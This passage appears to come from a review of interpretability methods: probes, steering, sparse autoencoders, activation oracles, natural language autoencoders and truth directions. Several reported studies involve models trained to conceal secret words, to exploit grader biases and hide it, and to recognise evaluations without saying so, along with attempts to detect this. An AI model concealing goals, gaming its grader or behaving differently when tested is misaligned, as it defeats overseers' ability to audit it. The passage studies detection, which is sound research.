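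An ordinary test of the model would catch many of these false fits. If the base and the source are the same sentence, every alignment map returns the original activation, so a model that can't choose the right name will fail. Researchers should therefore also report the model's accuracy without any intervention. Accuracy doesn't help them choose between two algorithms that always give the same answers.

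Sutter and colleagues also tested that harder case. They trained networks on a logical rule with two equivalent forms, "(p and q) or (q and r)" and "q and (p or r)". They forced some networks to store the intermediate results of the first form in chosen neurons, and others to store those of the second, so they knew which algorithm each network used. These are the approximate accuracies for interventions in the layer where they had stored the variables:

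| Algorithm built into the network | Alignment map | Accuracy for that algorithm | Accuracy for the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| (p and q) or (q and r) | Linear | 100% | 75% |
| q and (p or r) | Linear | 100% | 65% |
| Either | Nonlinear | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

Linear maps identified the right algorithm both times, and nonlinear maps didn't distinguish between the two algorithms. However, the researchers had built the variables into separate neurons, which is an especially simple form of linear encoding. The experiment therefore shows that linear maps work when their assumption is true, but it doesn't test them on a network that stores the variables nonlinearly.

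### The dilemma and some ways out

Sutter and colleagues call this the nonlinear representation dilemma. If researchers allow only linear maps, a success can't independently confirm that the encoding is linear, and a failure may only mean that the encoding is nonlinear. If they allow any map, success is almost certain whether or not the network uses the algorithm, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the result barely changes the odds that it does.

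A natural compromise is to limit the map's complexity. In the 410M model, nonlinear maps with one or two layers eventually fitted perfectly, but they needed more training than the eight-layer map. The size of map that an algorithm requires could therefore indicate how directly the model represents it. Probe capacity raises the same problem, and similar remedies are available, such as control tasks. But researchers have no agreed way to decide how much extra accuracy justifies a more complex map. Sutter and colleagues say that their Pythia results incline them towards linear encoding, but that they can't justify this formally. Even the linear map was sometimes more accurate than the model, which suggests that the map had learned part of the task.

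Testing on new kinds of input is more promising. In the main Pythia experiment, the test sentences were new but reused names from training. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, even the nonlinear map failed on the untrained 410M model. On the trained model, the nonlinear map was still perfect and the linear map was fairly accurate. The earlier success on the untrained model therefore depended on using the same names in training and testing.

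As with confounded examples, new inputs help only if they differ from the old ones in some way that a false fit might depend on, as the new names did. In the experiment with the two logical forms, the test inputs were all new random numbers, but the nonlinear maps still fitted both algorithms.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, develop the idea of generalisation further. They accept the theorem and are still inclined to say that a network implements an algorithm whenever some map fits, because such a map gives control over the network. But they deny that every such fit explains much, because a good explanation should predict what the system will do in new circumstances.

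Their main example is a child who can tell whether two pairs of pictures show the same relation, such as two matching shapes and two matching faces. If the child does this by comparing the pictures within each pair and then comparing the results, a child who can tell up from down should also succeed with pairs of arrows. If the child fails, this proposed algorithm was too general. The same reasoning applies to networks. Geiger and colleagues cite work in which researchers used linear maps to locate a model's variables, then predicted how the model would behave on variants of the task, such as prices in a different currency.

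They argue that such predictions are likely to succeed only if the map matches how the system itself works, since the new inputs must produce the right values of the variables. A table of answers for shapes and faces, for example, has no entry for arrows. This is a reason to prefer simple maps without assuming that they must be linear, and Geiger and colleagues expect some networks to need more complex ones.

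One of their arguments seems too optimistic, though. They point out that Sutter and colleagues found the required maps strikingly hard to learn, but that was for the algorithm that stored the first list of numbers. In most of the other experiments, a false fit was easy to get.

Prediction on new inputs provides a test that doesn't depend on the shape of the map, and false fits can fail it. It doesn't remove the dilemma completely, because two algorithms can make the same predictions for every new input that anyone has tried. It also doesn't settle the form of the encoding. The nonlinear map beat the linear one on new names in the trained Pythia model, but this could be because the model stores the variable nonlinearly or because the nonlinear map had more freedom to correct for noise.

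### Sufficient or necessary?

An interchange intervention tests whether changing one part of the activation is enough to change the output as predicted (sufficiency), but not whether the model needs that part (necessity). Suppose a model stores sentiment in two places and later layers use whichever signal is stronger. Putting a very strong positive signal in one place is enough to change the output, but deleting either signal has no effect because the other remains. If the later layers instead needed both signals to produce a positive word, each signal would be necessary but not sufficient on its own.

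Researchers usually test whether something is necessary by deleting it, as Tigges and colleagues did with the sentiment direction. In the small tests on Gemma-2 described earlier, the difference-in-means direction for refusals was sufficient, at least at the strength used. It was not necessary, because deleting it did not make refusals rarer.

Passing both tests still doesn't rule out an illusion. In the pronoun example, a sentence about a woman has the activation (1, 0), and deleting the diagonal gives

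(1, 0) − 0.71 × (0.71, 0.71) = (0.5, −0.5).

After the deletion, the second number is no longer 0. If the model is sensitive enough to that number, the deletion will also change the pronoun. The diagonal will then seem both sufficient and necessary, although the model normally uses neither of its parts.

*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusals to illustrate which claims an intervention can support. If changing the activations at a layer changes how often the model refuses, a researcher can say that the intervention has this effect on the prompts tested. The result doesn't show that the researcher has found *the* mechanism of refusal, or that the intervention would work against a new way of tricking the model.

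### Features that look separate

Interventions can also have effects that nobody was looking for. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated almost 383,000 sentences from a grammar that let them control four concepts: voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They trained several types of SAE on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Judged by correlations, the features looked well separated. Most responded to only one concept, although each concept was spread over at least 10 features.

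The researchers then steered with one feature at a time and measured every concept with probes on the last layer. They defined selectivity as the effect on the intended concept divided by the sum of the effects on all the others. Average selectivity was mostly between 0.25 and 0.33. A score of 0.25 means the side effects added up to four times the intended effect. With about eight other concept values in the sum, a typical side effect was about half as large as the intended one. A few features scored above 1.

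Part of this contrast may come from how Mueller and colleagues chose the features. They measured correlations for the features that best tracked each concept, but steered with those that had the largest estimated effect on the output, and these can be different features. In the main experiment, they also set each feature to five times its highest normal value, which could push activations well outside their usual range. They measured the effects with probes, not by judging generated text. The result is still a warning, because most studies of steering check only the intended concept.

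When Mueller and colleagues steered with two features together, the combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects, with an R² between 0.93 and 1.00. They conclude that the features act on separate subspaces even though each affects several concepts. But adding up doesn't require separate subspaces. If a probe reads the activation with weights r, then

r·(αd₁ + βd₂) = α(r·d₁) + β(r·d₂),

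even if d₁ and d₂ point in the same direction. The near-perfect sums may show only that the model responded to steering in a roughly linear way.

These side effects also make agreement between methods weaker evidence. A probe and an SAE feature may both track positive sentiment, and steering with the feature may make a review more positive. All three results would agree even if steering also changed the tense and the subject area, and a researcher who measured only sentiment would miss those changes.

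### What linear interventions still add

Linear interventions are still useful because they can fail in ways that probes can't. In the clock example, a network stores the time of day on a circle. Suppose DAS uses only midnight and 8 a.m. and finds the straight line between them. Copying the position along this line from 8 a.m. into midnight gives exactly 8 a.m., so the test succeeds. But noon and 8 a.m. have the same position along the line, so copying from noon into midnight also gives 8 a.m. The algorithm predicts noon, so the test fails. With enough different times, an interchange intervention can therefore reveal that one direction isn't enough.

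If the researcher copies two numbers instead of one, DAS can find the whole plane of the circle, and every hour will transfer correctly. Steering in a straight line from midnight to 8 a.m. would pass through points off the circle, but copying always produces a point that a real input could have produced. Success would show that a flat subspace contains the time of day, but not whether the times lie on a circle or a line within it.

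Some networks fail even this weaker test. In the smallest recurrent networks of Csordás and colleagues, which encoded symbols by magnitude, copying linear subspaces almost never produced the right sequence. The linear maps for Pythia also fitted poorly before the model had learned the task. Success with a linear map is therefore some evidence that a network uses a variable and stores it in a linear subspace, provided the same search fails on an untrained network and the result holds for new kinds of input.

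## Which tests avoid the shared assumptions, and how would one use them?

Researchers have three main candidate tests for checking agreement between probes, steering vectors and SAEs. Each avoids at least one of the assumptions these methods share but adds others.

| Test | What it drops | What it assumes instead |
|---|---|---|
| A language model trained to describe activations in words | Straight directions and sparsity | The description comes from the activation, not from the describing model's own knowledge |
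| Decomposition of the network's weights | Activations as the place to look | The weights split into simple parts, of which any input needs only a few |
| Prediction of behaviour on new inputs | Any particular form of encoding | The conclusion and its rivals predict different behaviour on those inputs |

A method that drops an assumption does not necessarily test it. If a method can read the time of day from a circle as easily as from a line, its success shows that the activation contains the time, but not whether the time is represented as a circle or a line. Such a method could still reveal that a probe has found the wrong concept.

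### Language models that describe activations

An activation oracle is a copy of a language model that researchers have trained to answer questions about activations. In Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), *Activation Oracles*, the question comes with placeholder tokens. At each placeholder, the researchers add the activation v to the oracle's own activation h, scaled to the same length:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ v/‖v‖.

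The oracle then answers a question such as "Is this sentiment positive?" Its training examples, about a million in total, include questions about hidden instructions, yes-or-no classification, and predicting the text before or after the activation. Because the oracle is a complete network, it could in principle detect nonlinear structure as well as linear structure.

Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on models that conceal information. One set of 20 models had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever using it, so the oracle can't have copied the word from the text. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looks inside the model. Across four such tasks, the oracles matched or beat all the earlier methods that look inside the model, including those based on SAEs. On three of the four, they also matched or beat methods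 that only question the model.

Most tests of activation-describing models lack this safeguard. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) asked factual questions, such as which currency a country uses. A describing model given Llama's activations answered 64% correctly, and so did an ordinary copy of Llama given only the text. With Ministral, the text alone gave better results, 68% to 61%. Li and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct the text from the activations, and answers based on the reconstruction were about as good on most of the questions. When the describing model knew facts that the model under study did not, it often answered from its own knowledge.

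For a concept such as sentiment, an oracle could agree with a probe simply by recovering the review's text from the activations and classifying the sentiment from that text. Comparing the oracle with a text-only model would show whether the activations added anything.

In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) improved the oracles' training and raised their score on a new benchmark from 0.24 to 0.44, where 0 is chance. The oracles still frequently invented details. Even after extra training on specific classification tasks, they never did better than simple linear probes. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles with blind spots for particular concepts that linear probes could still find in the activations.

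Repeated answers from one oracle were informative. Bauer and colleagues asked for the secret word ten times and kept only the cases where at least eight answers agreed. This raised accuracy from 47% to 94% but left just 19% of the cases. The ten answers share every assumption the oracle makes, but Bauer and colleagues could trust the agreement because they knew the secret words and could check how often the agreed answer was right. That check isn't possible for how a network stores sentiment, because nobody knows the right answer.

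Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) don't require questions about the activation. One language model describes an activation h in a few short passages, and another turns the description back into an activation ĥ. Training reduces the error ‖h − ĥ‖². In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built NLAs for Anthropic's Claude language models and recovered 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations.

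They also compared NLAs with SAEs. Earlier researchers had trained a version of Claude to exploit supposed biases in the model that graded it, and to conceal this. An auditing agent had to find the cause of this behaviour. With an NLA it could succeed without access to the training data, while an SAE trained at the same layer did not reliably help. The NLA had some advantage in this test, because it began as a copy of the audited model and so already contained what that model had learned about the biases.

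An NLA's description can be good enough to rebuild an activation without being true. Before the main training, Claude writes a summary of each text, and both parts of the NLA learn from these summaries. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* replaced them with deliberately false ones. The resulting NLA recovered 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for a normal one, though a judge rated 99.3% of its claims about the text implausible. Even for the normal NLA, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during training. One likely reason is that the descriptions nearly always quote the last word correctly, which seems to be most of what the reconstruction needs. These figures come from a small model. For one of Anthropic's larger NLAs, 64% of claims about themes and 24% of claims about details were plausible.

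Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured the same weakness in another way. The true description of an activation matched it better than descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. But when the competing description was a copy with one false claim, such as "copyright" in place of "trademark", the true description matched better only 60% of the time, and the margin of error includes the 50% expected by chance. Denamganaï also reports that Slava Chalnev, who independently invented a similar autoencoder, found that linear probes classified the same activations better.

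Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found strong agreement between NLA descriptions and SAE features. This is more informative than agreement between an SAE and a probe, because an NLA doesn't have to read activations linearly. But SAE features tend to be broad, and NLAs are most accurate about broad themes, so the two might agree only because both reflect the topic of the text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue more generally that successful reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to identify the activation.

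### Splitting up the weights

Oracles and NLAs still start from activations. Weight decomposition starts from the fixed numbers that a network uses to turn one layer's activations into the next layer's. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues split these weights into components that add up to the original:

W = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C.

Training favours simple components, and as few of them as possible for each input. In small networks whose structure the researchers already knew, including one with superposition, the method recovered the intended parts.

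Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey made the method more practical later that year in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*. Each component is now the product of two lists of numbers, u and v, and its effect on an activation is

P h = (v·h)u.

The component reads the activation along v, as a probe does, and writes along u, as a steering vector does. So the method still assumes straight directions and a form of sparsity. However, its training includes a causal check, which randomly weakens the components estimated to be unimportant for an input and penalises any change in the output.

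In the clock example, suppose a layer adds eight hours to the time by rotating the circle 120°. No single component can rotate a plane, so the method needs two, and both must be active at almost every hour. Any two perpendicular reading directions in the plane would work equally well, so the individual directions would be arbitrary. But the need for a pair would be a sign that one direction isn't enough.

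In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), Christensen and Riggs applied the approach to GPT-2 small and found components for concepts such as golf and basketball. These results are modest compared with what SAEs have produced in much larger models.

Weight decomposition could nevertheless be a useful test. Suppose a probe, a steering vector and an SAE feature for sentiment all point along a direction d. If later layers read sentiment along d, some components should have a reading direction close to d, and removing them should change the output's sentiment more than its other properties. The cosine similarity between d and the closest reading direction would need a baseline that accounts for searching many components, like the one for SAE features. If no component reads along d, either the model uses sentiment in some other way or the decomposition has missed the relevant component.

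### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

Predictions about new inputs are the least restrictive test, because they don't require the concept to have any particular form. They also avoid the problem that a flexible enough causal map can fit almost any algorithm. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied an early version of Claude that sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began. The researchers suspected that the training data contained prompts translated into English with answers left in the original language. They searched the data and found such pairs, which could not have been put there by a fault in how NLAs read activations.

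Their other example is harder to interpret. Language models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and may then behave differently. The researchers predicted that NLA descriptions would mention testing more often in evaluations than in ordinary use, and less often after the prompts were rewritten to be more realistic. They also steered the model towards or away from the idea of being tested and expected the descriptions to change accordingly. The results broadly fitted all three predictions. In ordinary coding sessions, 4% of transcripts contained a description that mentioned testing. The figure was above 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its own words.

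Šekrst and Geld object that a state that tracks artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would have changed in the same way. This is a fair criticism of the comparison with ordinary use and of the rewritten prompts, since both change how a prompt looks. The steering vector is harder to explain this way, because it came from a matched control and a statement that the model was being tested. But adding a vector for the idea of testing might make the descriptions mention tests even if the model had not recognised one.

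Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, obtained a label from the model's behaviour instead. They trained a Qwen model on about 164,000 invented documents about models that print the symbol § whenever they think someone is testing them. Further training stopped the model from discussing tests or the symbol in its reasoning. On one set of harmful requests, the model printed the symbol 5% of the time, which rose to 94% when the researchers added a statement that the conversation was an evaluation. The requests didn't change, so their formatting can't explain the increase. But the label isn't perfect. In one set of simulated workplace scenarios, the same statement raised the rate only from 0.2% to 0.4%.

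Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the symbol from activations recorded before it appeared. They used ten linear probes, activation oracles, and 22 versions of the Jacobian Lens, which uses a linear approximation of the model's remaining layers to check which words those layers favour. None was reliable. Oracles can read activations nonlinearly, so the assumption that concepts are linear directions probably doesn't fully explain the failure. The researchers had built every method on the original model, and their training may have changed how the model represents tests. The methods therefore also shared the assumption that these representations stayed the same. Researchers make this assumption whenever they use such tools on a model after further training.

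The Jacobian Lens shows that a method can be linear even if it looks quite different from a probe. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (de Senneville, Bou and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for models that answer questions about images, replacing the part of the model that produces the answer with a linear approximation. With 16 training images, this identified attributes such as colour and material with 74% accuracy, compared with 70% for an ordinary probe. It also named 51% of colours that had played no part in the approximation. Because the direction comes from the model's own computation, agreement with a probe would suggest that the model uses the information, but it wouldn't test whether the encoding is linear.

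### A procedure for checking agreement

These tests help only if a researcher knows which explanation they are meant to rule out. One way to proceed is as follows:

1. State the conclusion exactly, including the model, layer, concept and kind of text. Specify whether it concerns what the activations contain, what the model uses, or the form in which the model stores it.
2. List everything the agreeing methods take for granted, including the examples and the choice of layer.
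3. Name a rival explanation that would produce the same agreement.
4. Choose a test on which the conclusion and the rival predict different results, as Schupbach's criterion requires.
5. Before running it, fix the measure, the null baseline and the result that will count as a pass.
6. Report every result, including failed tests and discarded runs.

The test in step 4 only has to avoid the assumption that would be false if the rival explanation were true. If the rival explanation is a curved encoding, another linear method won't help. If it is a confound in the examples, a linear probe on examples without the confound is a good test, and probably a better one than an oracle, which might recover the text and guess the answer from it.

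Step 5 matters because the choice of measure can decide the result. When Bauer and colleagues tested whether an oracle could detect flattery in a model's reasoning, the oracle's accuracy was exactly at chance because it nearly always answered "no". Its AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold, was 0.83. A researcher who saw both numbers before choosing a measure could report either success or failure.

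Denamganaï's study is a good example of step 6. Besides its two main hypotheses, it included a registered prediction that fluent false claims would be harder to reject than mechanical word swaps. The opposite happened, and the paper reports this alongside the predictions that succeeded.

### Do language models have a truth direction?

In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark gave Llama models short true and false statements on simple topics such as cities, translations and numbers. The activations for true and false statements formed visibly separate groups. Probes trained on one topic often worked on others, and adding a difference-in-means vector could make a model treat a false statement as true. Marks and Tegmark concluded that sufficiently large models represent the truth of factual statements linearly.

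A precise version of the claim might be that, at a given layer, a single linear direction separates true from false statements whatever their topic or wording. A probe and a difference in means that agree on this direction both assume that truth is represented linearly, that one direction is enough, and that the examples differ only in truth. The last assumption could be wrong. A simple true statement such as "Paris is in France" also names a city and a country that are associated with each other, so both methods could have found this association instead of truth.

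Negated statements help show whether a probe tracks truth or only association. "Paris is not in Italy" is true, even though Paris and Italy don't belong together. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), Levinstein and Herrmann found that earlier truth probes by Azaria and Mitchell failed on negated statements, and Marks and Tegmark took this as a sign that the probes had learned something that merely correlates with truth. Those probes were small neural networks with several hidden layers, so they were not limited to linear directions, but this flexibility didn't help because they could fit the training statements equally well by tracking association instead of truth.

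Marks and Tegmark saw a related problem in their own data. The directions for affirmative and negated statements did not always line up, and could be nearly at right angles. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler explained this in *Truth Is Universal* (2024) with two directions instead of one. Let t be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let n be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Apart from noise, the activation is

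a = μ + t g + t n q,

where μ is an average, g is a general truth direction and q is a direction whose relation to truth reverses under negation.

| Statement | t (truth) | n (affirmative or negated) | t × n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Paris is in Italy | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Italy | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | 1 |

The last column is 1 whenever the sentence names Paris and France together, so q behaves just as a direction for association would. For affirmative statements, the difference in means is 2(g + q). For negated statements, it is 2(g − q). The dot product of the two is

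4(‖g‖² − ‖q‖²),

so they are at right angles if g and q are equally long. A probe that points along g + q gives a true negated statement a score of ‖g‖² − ‖q‖², measured from the midpoint between true and false. It gets negated statements right if g is longer, performs at chance if the lengths are equal, and gets them backwards if q is longer.

With equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, the q terms cancel and the difference in means is 2g. Bürger and colleagues found the same two-dimensional pattern in Gemma, Llama and Mistral models. A classifier based on this pattern separated true from false statements with 94% accuracy.

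The main failure was therefore in the training data. One dimension was also too few to describe how true and false statements differ, although the single direction g is enough to distinguish them in both affirmative and negated statements. The result is still consistent with linearity, since g and q are both linear directions. A linear probe on negated statements was enough to expose the problem. Three linear methods trained or selected on affirmative statements alone would have agreed on g + q, and adding a fourth such method would not have exposed the problem.

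A researcher who ran the negation test today could set the pass mark in advance. A good pass mark would be accuracy within five percentage points of the probe's accuracy on affirmative statements. Beating chance is too easy a test of whether a single direction represents truth. With 200 negated statements, half of them true, the accuracy of a guessing probe has a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, so a score of 57% would be only just distinguishable from chance. Under the stricter pass mark, 70% would count as a failure, even though it shows that the probe has learned something relevant. A score of 20% would suggest that the probe mostly tracks association.

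More recent studies have tried larger changes of setting. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao et al., 2025) found that not all models have a consistent truth direction, and that more capable models tend to have a clearer one. In models that had one, probes trained on simple statements also worked on logical combinations and question answering. *Exploring the Generalization of LLM Truth Directions on Conversational Formats* (Ichmoukhamedov and Martens, 2025) found that probes transferred well between short conversations that end with a lie, but poorly to longer ones where the lie comes earlier. Adding the same phrase to the end of every conversation considerably improved transfer to the longer ones. This suggests that the position of the activation caused the poor transfer, since the phrase doesn't change whether anything in the conversation is true.

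Ying and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested probes across many kinds of truth and lying. The probes transferred well between most kinds but failed on some, including lies that tell users what they want to hear. A linear probe trained on all kinds together worked well. This is good evidence that a general linear direction exists and that probes trained on a single kind often miss it. For steering, however, directions specific to one kind worked better than the general one.

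| Assumption | Test that challenged it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The examples differ only in truth | Negated statements | Fails for purely affirmative training data |
| One direction is enough | Comparing affirmative with negated statements, and steering across kinds of truth | Fails as a full description, but one direction can read truth across many settings |
| The encoding is straight | Linear probes trained on mixed data | No failure so far, but these tests could miss a gentle curve |

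Another possible explanation is that the probe detects the model's own answer instead of truth, since the two almost always match on easy facts. The arithmetic study described earlier found a subspace that seemed to represent truth but contained the model's answer. Statements that the model gets wrong would separate the two, because a probe for the model's answer should make the same mistakes as the model. An activation oracle would be a poor choice for this test. Karvonen and colleagues trained theirs on questions about whether statements are true, so it could recover the statement and classify it using facts stored in its own weights.

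### Assumptions and analysis choices in published work

Researchers rarely set out their assumptions in this way. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, checked ten papers on SAEs, probes, circuits and causal abstraction. None had a section that stated the assumptions its causal claims needed. Six discussed some of the assumptions, and none included a test that Lin and Liu counted as able to refute the claim. In a larger audit, two people coded 30 papers and again found no such section, but they saw only titles, abstracts and basic publication details, so they could not tell what sections the papers contained. The ten-paper check is better evidence, although the sample was small and hand-picked and only one person coded it.

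Lin and Liu want authors to say in the abstract whether they are making a causal claim and what strategy supports it. They also want authors to number their assumptions, test each one or say what would count against it, and explain how the conclusions would change if that assumption were false. For example, authors who steer a model with an SAE feature may need to assume that the SAE's directions are the ones the network uses, and if so, they should state that assumption.

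Even a researcher who states every assumption must make many smaller choices. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how such choices affect circuits, the sets of connections that supposedly produce a behaviour. The behaviour was GPT-2 small completing sentences with the right name. Mahale varied seven choices, such as how to disable a connection and how to score the result, using only options found in published software. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short claim about which layers were responsible and how many connections were involved.

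If n_c of the N combinations give claim c, the chance that two of them give different claims is

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / [N(N − 1)].

F was 73.2%. The most common claim, that early layers were responsible for the behaviour, covered 41% of the combinations, and the next most common, that late layers were, covered 28%. Using the same scoring method throughout reduced F only to 59.4%. Much of the disagreement came from the size of the circuits, but when Mahale removed size from the claims and compared only circuits of the same size, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed about the layers.

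Random circuits of the same sizes disagreed in 38.2% of pairs, so the real ones contain information. Without the correction for size, the random circuits looked more stable than the real ones, so a null baseline can mislead if the comparison isn't fair. Mahale fixed the hypotheses and passing thresholds before the main run, and reported that one of the seven search methods crashed every time. The results cover one small model and one task, and Mahale has planned a replication on a second model.

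A researcher can apply this approach to agreement between methods without first settling which choices are correct. For the truth direction, they could vary the layer, the token position, the topics, the wording and the strength of the penalty on the probe's weights, then report the share of combinations in which the probe passes the negation test. If it passes only at one layer and with one template, the claim should be limited to that layer and template.
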